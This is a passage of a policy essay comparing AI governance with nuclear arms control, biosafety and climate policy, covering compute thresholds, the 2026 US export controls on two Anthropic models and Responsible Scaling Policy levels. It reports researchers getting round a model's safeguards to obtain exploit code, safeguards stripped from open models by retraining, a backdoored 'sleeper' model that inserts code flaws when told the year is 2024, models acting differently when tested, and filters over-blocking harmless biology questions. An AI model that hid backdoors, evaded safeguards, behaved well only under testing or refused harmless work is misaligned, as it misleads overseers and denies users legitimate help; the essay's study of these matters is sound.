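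Several authors have designed treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a computing power threshold above which developers would face strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, information security and how they run their companies. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant to prevent superintelligence. Its drafters admit that many of their numerical limits are guesses, included to make the text concrete, but point out that the NPT left the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

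In November 2026 the lawyers Martin and Kelly argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

The Baruch Plan has also been revived as a model for AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares a non-proliferation regime and verified limits on AI with an international monopoly. It finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, because national projects would be forbidden, but countries would have to give up some sovereignty. The Soviet Union rejected the same concession in 1946, and it's hard to see why China or the United States would accept it now unless each feared its own AI projects as much as its rival's.

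### Plutonium and computing power

The best argument for borrowing nuclear controls is that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and training the largest AI models requires many thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of those chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the best of them, relying on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) estimate that the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's computing power for building AI. Sastry and colleagues, one of the groups in Hatz's review, argue that chips therefore give governments a way to control AI that data and algorithms do not.

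Chips are harder to trace than plutonium, however. Nuclear materials give off distinctive radiation, and inspectors can detect tiny amounts of them long after someone has moved the rest. Smuggled chips leave no such trace, and smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China.

The unit of measurement is a bigger problem. The 8 kg figure for plutonium is based on physics. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and although better designs can use less, eighty years of progress haven't reduced the requirement to a few grams. For AI, the usual proposal is to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Biden administration set the threshold for its 2023 reporting rule at 10^26 operations. A leading chip of that year could perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One such chip would take about 8,000 years to reach the threshold, while about 29,000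 of them could reach it in 100 days.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the number needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, the threshold would age like this:

| Years after setting the threshold | Operations needed for the same performance | Chips needed for 100 days |
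|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 57 |

Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so after four years the requirement could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 11 to nearly 800. The table assumes that chips don't improve, but they do, so the figures in the last column probably fall too slowly.

A regulator who wanted to keep watching models of the same ability would therefore have to lower the threshold repeatedly, until it covered universities and small firms. One who wanted to watch only the few leading developers would have to raise it as their training runs grew. A fixed threshold can still be useful for a while, since a new and dangerous ability will often appear first in one of the largest models, and the delay before other developers can match it gives everyone else time to prepare.

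Plutonium accounting can detect theft because a thief leaves less plutonium behind. Someone who steals a trained model's weights copies a file, perhaps a terabyte or two in size, and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. Klyman and Piliero observe that many models one generation behind the best are freely available, and that users can cheaply remove their safeguards with a little further training.

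A copied model still needs chips to run. A thief could use it on a modest number of machines, but serving millions of people or running a large team of AI agents takes a data centre, so controls on chips still limit what someone can do with stolen weights. These controls help most against harms that require constant computing on a huge scale, and least against those that require only a few good answers from the model.

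### Non-proliferation or resilience?

Afina and Lewis object that the IAEA's methods depend on materials that governments can withhold and inspectors can detect. AI is mostly software, and more of it is becoming open to everyone. They also wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do.

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues from the same difference that states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible, and that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Röhrlich's history weakens this argument a little, because the founders of the IAEA were as unsure about the future of nuclear energy as today's policymakers are about AI. But the founders knew what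 the bomb could do. People who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible will find it harder to agree on inspections for it.

The sharpest critics accept that controlling inputs can work in principle. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel. Cartels work only if their members control something that others can't get elsewhere. The lead in chips is temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse hardware. Controls gain time, so governments should decide how to use it. If free models are good enough for most business, military and criminal uses, few countries will need a large stock of restricted chips.

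The article also points out that having even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. It allows that superintelligence might be an exception, if the first country to build it gained a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's call and the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* are about superintelligence, so the argument is much weaker against them than against a cartel for today's chatbots.

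Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. A model that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich replies that most nuclear proliferation crises were arguments over where that line was. Iran's enrichment programme is an example, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they run for longer. Governments negotiated the nuclear line over many years and could try to negotiate one for AI, but they would have no equivalent of measuring how enriched uranium is.

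In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want policymakers to make resilience their main approach instead of non-proliferation. They argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling, so stopping the spread would take drastic surveillance and extraordinary international cooperation. It would also concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everybody. They add that the model is often a poor place to stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a chatbot whether the user is running a marketing campaign or a fraud, but an email provider can scan for fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

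This argument is convincing for frequent, small-scale harms, because defenders can learn from each attack, but less so for a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. Resilience also takes time to build, and restricting a model can provide that time. Anthropic combined the two approaches in June 2026, when it released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who would use it to defend computer systems, and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Plans like this use non-proliferation to give defenders a head start, which is a more modest aim than the NPT's and a more realistic one if others will soon catch up.

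### Could inspectors verify an AI treaty?

Nuclear verification has sometimes depended on clever measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The treaty covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so experts built a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Researchers trying to understand what happens inside a model can't yet produce evidence that all experts, let alone two hostile governments, would accept.

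Mauricio Baker reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2023 after studying the successes and failures of nuclear verification. Hatz reports that Baker thinks the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. This would require focusing on what inspectors can check, above all chips, and developing the technical methods and institutions in advance.

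The two positions are compatible because they concern different promises. Inspectors might confirm that a country has declared its large data centres and isn't using them for a forbidden training run, but not that a finished model will never do anything dangerous. A treaty that limited training would therefore be easier to verify than one that required safe behaviour, even though safe behaviour is the goal.

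Better technology may not be the main requirement. A later article in AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could make a slowdown credible by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without waiting for futuristic devices. Röhrlich's account of nuclear history partly supports this, because governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. Such an arrangement might also lapse, as New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026 after both sides had practised verification for decades.

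Sharing safety technology may be easier than limiting AI. Klyman and Piliero recall that the Americans shared the idea of permissive action links with the Soviets. These coded locks stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI, something each side would want its rival to have. But Ding, another author in Hatz's review, says complex safety technologies are hard to share without a lot of trust, because explaining them can expose secrets about the systems they protect.

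### Uses that don't need a close match

Most of these objections assume that people want to copy a nuclear institution, but Hatz finds that many authors use the comparison for other purposes. Deterrence theory gives them a vocabulary for rivalry between states, which they can use to describe both how AI resembles nuclear weapons and how it differs from them. Nuclear failures serve as warnings. For example, a plan for AI that locks in one country's lead is likely to fail, as the Baruch Plan did. And because serious people once proposed international ownership of atomic energy, equally ambitious ideas are easier to discuss today.

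This is a fair answer to critics who think listing differences is enough to dismiss the analogy, because a difference can itself be instructive. Knowing that inspectors can't account for copied weights, for instance, gives a treaty's designers reason to look at chips and at security inside companies. But the review can't show how often the comparison misleads people, because Hatz included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, and their authors had presumably found it useful. An official who hears "an IAEA for AI" in a speech may well imagine a body that can find hidden models the way inspectors find uranium dust.

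The third use is also hard to test. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 people took seriously proposals that would normally have seemed extreme, because the bomb had created a sense of crisis. If so, AI policymakers who borrow those proposals won't necessarily be taken as seriously without a similar sense of crisis.

### How the United States withdrew two models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls, a tool of non-proliferation policy, to particular AI models. These controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology to foreigners. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that let officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

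On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes them as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

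The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and complained that the order gave no details of the security concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic later trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models came back the next day under what Bove called a fragile truce (*Anthropic’s AI models are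 back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

The episode is a good test of how non-proliferation works on software, but it isn't evidence that comparing AI with nuclear war changed American policy, because both sides described the problem as one of cybersecurity. A government can make a model unavailable worldwide within hours if one company runs it on its own servers, which nobody could do with plutonium already abroad. The same order would have achieved very little against a model whose weights were public. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

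According to Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could also find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the order took a useful tool from hundreds of millions of people and denied attackers almost nothing that the Amazon report had revealed.

The legal question was whether giving foreigners access to Fable counted as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But the foreigner has to receive the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never gets its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that users might extract a model's abilities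 through distillation, training another model on its answers. The essay doubts this argument, because the rules for software exclude the machine-readable form of a program even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025.

The order also affected other developers. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a wider release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. It accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, but calls on Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI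 model disappear* suggests that the order had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic than with the model. By October, the administration had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models it covered or whether it let companies share them with foreign governments.

This kind of secrecy is a problem for anyone who hopes to build an NPT for AI. Countries accepted nuclear inspections under published rules, in return for a promise of civilian technology. In June 2026 America's allies, like its enemies, lost access to two leading models overnight and without explanation. A government considering Scharre's bargain would have good reason to ask for a guarantee that this would not happen again, or to build its own models.

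### Drug regulators, sea captains and bank examiners

Critics of the nuclear model have proposed several alternatives. Afina and Lewis suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, thorough audits and a risk assessment for each product. For an international body, they prefer a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI Frontiers also recommends the Food and Drug Administration as a model, along with the organisations that set standards for civil aviation and telecommunications.

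Klyman and Piliero look to agreements that limit behaviour rather than the technology itself. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required American and Soviet ships to keep their distance and give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly warn each other about AI accidents or the start of a large training run. The Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and a similar rule for AI would give each government a reason to supervise its own developers. Such agreements can last longer than a limit on computing operations because better algorithms don't make them obsolete. But they also restrict less, since a country that gives proper notice can still train any model it likes.

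Drug regulation is closer to nuclear regulation than supporters of the drug-regulator model suggest. The newest group of works that Hatz reviewed focuses on the safety rules for nuclear power stations rather than on the IAEA. Those rules are the source of "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to demonstrate that its risks are below a limit before it may go ahead. Drug companies also have to prove their case before selling a medicine. Other authors borrow from nuclear liability law, which makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident and requires it to carry insurance.

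Approval before release would come too late for some dangers. A drug in a laboratory fridge harms nobody, but a developer may use a powerful AI system internally for months before selling it, and during that time could lose control of it or have its weights stolen. This is the best reason to put outsiders inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. The company compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside large banks and monitor their risk management.

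Bank examiners deal with problems that IAEA inspectors rarely meet. Banks are private companies whose business changes constantly, and examiners have to judge whether managers are taking sensible risks, which no measurement of 8 kg can settle. This makes bank examination a fairly good model for AI. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or send them away, whereas METR's staff were there because Anthropic had invited them. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. An IAEA inspector who finds a serious violation reports it to an agency that can take the matter to the UN Security Council. METR can publish what it finds but has no power to make Anthropic stop.

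## Biology as a source of threat models and safety rules

People concerned about AI treat biological weapons as a harm that AI might help someone cause, and laboratory safety as a guide to handling AI itself. Neither idea depends on the other, since a model that couldn't help with biology might still need strict containment, and a company could block every question about viruses without copying any of its rules from a laboratory.

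### How bioweapons became a standard test

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. The policy covered catastrophes that a model directly caused, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two main sources Anthropic saw were people misusing a model, for example to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model acting and copying itself against its makers' wishes. The company started its misuse testing with bioweapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026), and some companies have since added filters that block bioweapons requests.

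Bioweapons suit this kind of test better than nuclear weapons. A chatbot can't supply plutonium, but it might supply some of the know-how that most people lack for making a biological weapon. A pathogen can also spread by itself, so a small group could do enormous damage. Testers can measure how much a model helps, which researchers call "uplift", by comparing how well people do on the same task with the model and with only search engines and textbooks.

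Grouping AI with pandemics probably made this choice easier, because biosecurity specialists and AI safety researchers had shared centres and funders for years. But Anthropic justified it by pointing to what models might enable, not to a list of global dangers, and a company worried about misuse would probably have thought of bioweapons even without the grouping.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known types of weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

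### What the trials of novices found

By 2025 AI models were outscoring experts on written biology questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published that April, OpenAI's o3 answered about 44 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, but the groups were small and the trial didn't test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

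*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gain on tasks that people can do at a computer. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold. (The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.) In one coding task the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. But on a set of long virology problems, novices with AI did no better than those without it.

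Laboratory work is a harder test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do it, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody helped either group, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

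| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and superforecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no measurable difference to the main result, but too few people finished for the trial to show much. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The participants with AI got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success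 on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Beginners often can't tell when a model is wrong, and on one task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading instructions.

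People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that 73 of the 77 participants with AI failed in a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and join the steps together, which the trial left out. However, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. It is good evidence that those models didn't give ordinary beginners a virologist's skills, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

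Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials could settle the question, but they take so long that developers have released better models by the time the results arrive.

Testing novices may also miss the people a model would help most. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". That wording doesn't establish that any of them wanted a weapon. Trained scientists can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills that the students lacked, so a model might help them more. But there are far fewer of them, so it is hard to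 say which group adds more to the risk.

### Did bioweapons displace loss of control?

Anthropic's first policy doesn't suggest that work on bioweapons took the place of work on loss of control, although companies have limited staff for testing. The policy required level 3 protection for a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks it developed with ARC Evals, a group that specialised in testing for this ability.

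Anthropic later treated the two triggers differently. In October 2024 it downgraded the self-copying trigger to a "checkpoint", because it no longer thought such modest abilities required level 3. If a model reached the checkpoint, the company would test it further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. When the company first used level 3, in May 2025, the new restrictions on what users could get from the model covered only CBRN weapons.

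Loss of control is harder to measure than bioweapons risk. In a bioweapons trial, testers can compare people who have the model with people who don't, but they have no such control group when testing whether a model would sabotage its developer. The model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's AI research threshold, but admitted that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

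Bioweapons and loss of control both fitted the same basic rule, which was to test a model for a dangerous ability and add precautions if it had one. Companies could try out the rule on bioweapons, where testing was easiest. The current policy has two thresholds for weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. But the protections are uneven. Users run into bioweapons filters every day, while much of the company's promise on misaligned AI is to describe the risk and its monitoring in regular reports.

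### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use. The table compares the 2023 version with the laboratory system, as described in *Biosafety Level 2 Criteria* and in *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of an earlier edition of the US government's manual.

| | Laboratory biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels (2023) |
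|---|---|---|
| What is classified | Work with a particular microbe | AI models, by their dangerous abilities |
| Evidence | How severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether a treatment exists, past laboratory infections, and the planned procedures | Tests of the model during and after training, and attempts by experts to misuse it |
| Who decides | Laboratory directors and lead researchers, with the institution's biosafety committee | Anthropic, with advice from outside experts |
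| Level 1 | Microbes that don't make healthy adults ill; basic good practice | Models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program; no special measures |
| Level 2 | Moderate hazards; trained staff, restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that may create splashes or airborne droplets | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; basic security and training to refuse harmful requests |
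| Level 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled; airflow that keeps them inside the laboratory | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously; strong protection against theft, and intensive testing before release |
| Level 4 | Life-threatening microbes, usually without a treatment; the most complex containment | Left undefined, to be written before Anthropic trained a level 3 model |

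A microbe's properties are usually known before anyone assigns it a biosafety level, often because doctors have already treated people with the disease it causes. Anthropic acknowledged that its higher AI safety levels were for systems nobody had built, and compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". A model's abilities may also be discovered only after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting any ability that someone could add for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training the model.

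Biologists sometimes face the same problem. Several have engineered a microbe and found it unexpectedly virulent. But they can keep the microbe in a sealed cabinet while they investigate, whereas an AI company can withdraw a model after release only if it hasn't published the weights.

The laboratory system is also meant to protect people from accidents with germs, whereas most of Anthropic's level 3 measures are meant to stop thieves and malicious users. Despite the name, those measures are closer to biosecurity, which keeps germs away from people who would misuse them. Biosafety for AI would mean containing a model that might escape by itself, a danger the 2023 policy did include.

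Anthropic first applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out that the model needed it, though it had not established that it did. The laboratory manual likewise advises people to consider extra safeguards when they lack the information to judge a risk. Anthropic added AI filters that scan questions and answers in real time, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because a model's weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice.

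Version 3.4 of the policy, still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), keeps only part of this scheme. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its present safeguards, but it found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. It had already dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below.

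Biosafety has moved in the same direction. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* tells laboratories to assess risks case by case, because many readers of earlier editions had assumed that a microbe's risk group determined the laboratory level it needed. Risk also depends on procedure. In one experiment, careless use of a machine produced about 200 times as much airborne material as careful use of the same machine. The US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, also treats risk assessment as its core principle. Anthropic attributes its change to its own experience, so it doesn't seem to have borrowed this second lesson from biology, though doing so could have saved it time.

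Anthropic's promise to pause changed more than its safety levels did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. It now promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. A laboratory without level 4 facilities can't use the same argument to justify working with Ebola on an open bench.

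*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. It is hard to avoid blocking harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99 per cent of the dangerous questions but also blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will block about 1,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. According to the US laboratory manual, needlessly strict safeguards tempt people to get round them, and scientists who can't get an answer from a chatbot are probably tempted in the same way.

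A week later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Laboratories have lapses too, which is why they monitor their airflow and test their cabinets regularly. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but outsiders would find it hard to discover such a gap on their own.

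GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends that scientists show proof of proper biosafety practice before they get access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. This proposal applies biosafety rules to the people who use AI, so it doesn't depend on any resemblance between a model and a microbe. It would mainly prevent accidents, and would do less to stop a determined attacker with a reputable laboratory.

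### Asilomar in 1975 and 2017

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the estimated risk. Eden (*The Singularity Controversy*, 2016) cites this as a precedent for AI and says everyone observed the moratorium. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that gave local biosafety committees a role in approving experiments.

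Several conditions helped this to work. The field was small, and many American researchers depended on the NIH, which required every institution it funded to follow its guidelines. The moratorium covered a few specific experiments, lasted only months, and came before genetic engineering was a big business. Scientists could also test their fears in the laboratory, and the NIH relaxed the rules as reassuring evidence came in. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting offers little guidance on misuse.

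In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to the same conference centre, drawing on its reputation. They produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants who voted. Under the principles, developers should avoid a race that cuts corners on safety and place strict controls on AI systems that could improve themselves. A moratorium and rules had made the original meeting effective, but the 2017 principles didn't identify any experiment to stop, and no funder could enforce them.

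The institute's open letter of March 2023 was closer to what Berg had proposed, because it called for a six-month halt to a particular activity. A footnote listed human cloning and gain-of-function research among the examples of technologies that society had paused. The comparison with biology was clearly part of the argument for a policy. But the conditions for a successful pause were missing, because the leading AI companies had private money and strong competitors, and none of them stopped.

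Eden cites Katja Grace's research for an important difference between Asilomar and AI. The dangers discussed in 1975 seemed "overwhelmingly immediate", whereas in 2016 experts thought human-level AI was at least fifteen years away. That gap has narrowed a great deal. By 2023 Anthropic was writing rules for risks it thought the next generation of models might pose.

### Reviewing and withholding research

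American policy on dual-use biology began in 2012 with a list of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. Federal agencies had to review research they funded on any of these if it was likely to have one of seven worrying effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. A list like this can miss new dangers, but it tells researchers when to ask for a review.

AI has no equivalent list. A method that makes a model better at reasoning may improve its answers about both cancer drugs and nerve agents, and its inventors may not have thought about either. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. This encouraged some reflection, but they had already finished the research. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is a better substitute because it measures what the model can do, so reviewers don't have to guess from the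 research plan.

Withholding results has a poor record even in biology. In late 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two teams leave key details out of papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The government had no workable way to share them with only the scientists who needed them. The board changed its mind the following March after seeing revised versions, and both papers came out later that year.

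OpenAI tried something similar in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It withheld the largest version because it worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already released their own version in August. Withholding the model therefore delayed public access by about six months, and the danger turned out to be small at the time.

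A biologist who publishes a dangerous method can't control who uses it. An AI company has more control, because it can let people use a model without giving them a copy and can change the model's filters later. Anthropic relied on this when it released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June 2026. OpenAI had less control over GPT-2's staged release, because each stage put another set of weights on the internet.

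Secrecy is harder to interpret in AI than in biology. Biologists build their careers on publishing, so withholding a result for safety sets them back, while an AI company may gain from secrecy. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, and the secrecy made it harder for them to check the company's claims.

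### Gain-of-function experiments

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a microbe new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. Supporters say this can improve vaccines and help people spot dangerous strains early. Critics fear that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent. They have some evidence, since the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004. The US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS from October 2014 to December 2017.

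Some people make the same complaint about a branch of AI safety research in which researchers deliberately train models to behave badly so that they can study the behaviour. The researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. In January 2024 a team led by Anthropic described models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. That was useful to know, and nobody could have learned it as clearly by waiting for a model to develop such behaviour by itself.

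The comparison is weak for small models. Even a tiny quantity of a more contagious virus is dangerous because it multiplies, but a weak model that behaves badly can't copy itself or find computers to run on, so a leak would do little harm. This would change if the model could survive without human help, an ability that Anthropic made a trigger for level 3 in 2023. Researchers can lower the risk by using the least capable model that shows the behaviour they want to study, though some kinds of deception may appear only in very capable models.

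Others extend the comparison with gain-of-function research to all training of more powerful AI, as the 2023 open letter did. It fits better in one way, because developers are creating new abilities before they know how to control them. But the American pause on gain-of-function research initially affected only about twenty projects, all publicly funded. A similar pause on training more capable AI would halt the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies, and the government couldn't impose it just by withholding grants.

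## Climate change as a model for expert panels and summits

The 2023 statement on extinction left out climate change, and its drafters never said why, but climate policy has done a lot to shape how governments discuss AI with one another. Governments now have panels of scientists who report on the evidence, a series of summits, and a vocabulary that includes "tipping points". The panels draw most on climate policy, although they lack the feature that makes the climate panel unusual.

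### How governments approve climate science

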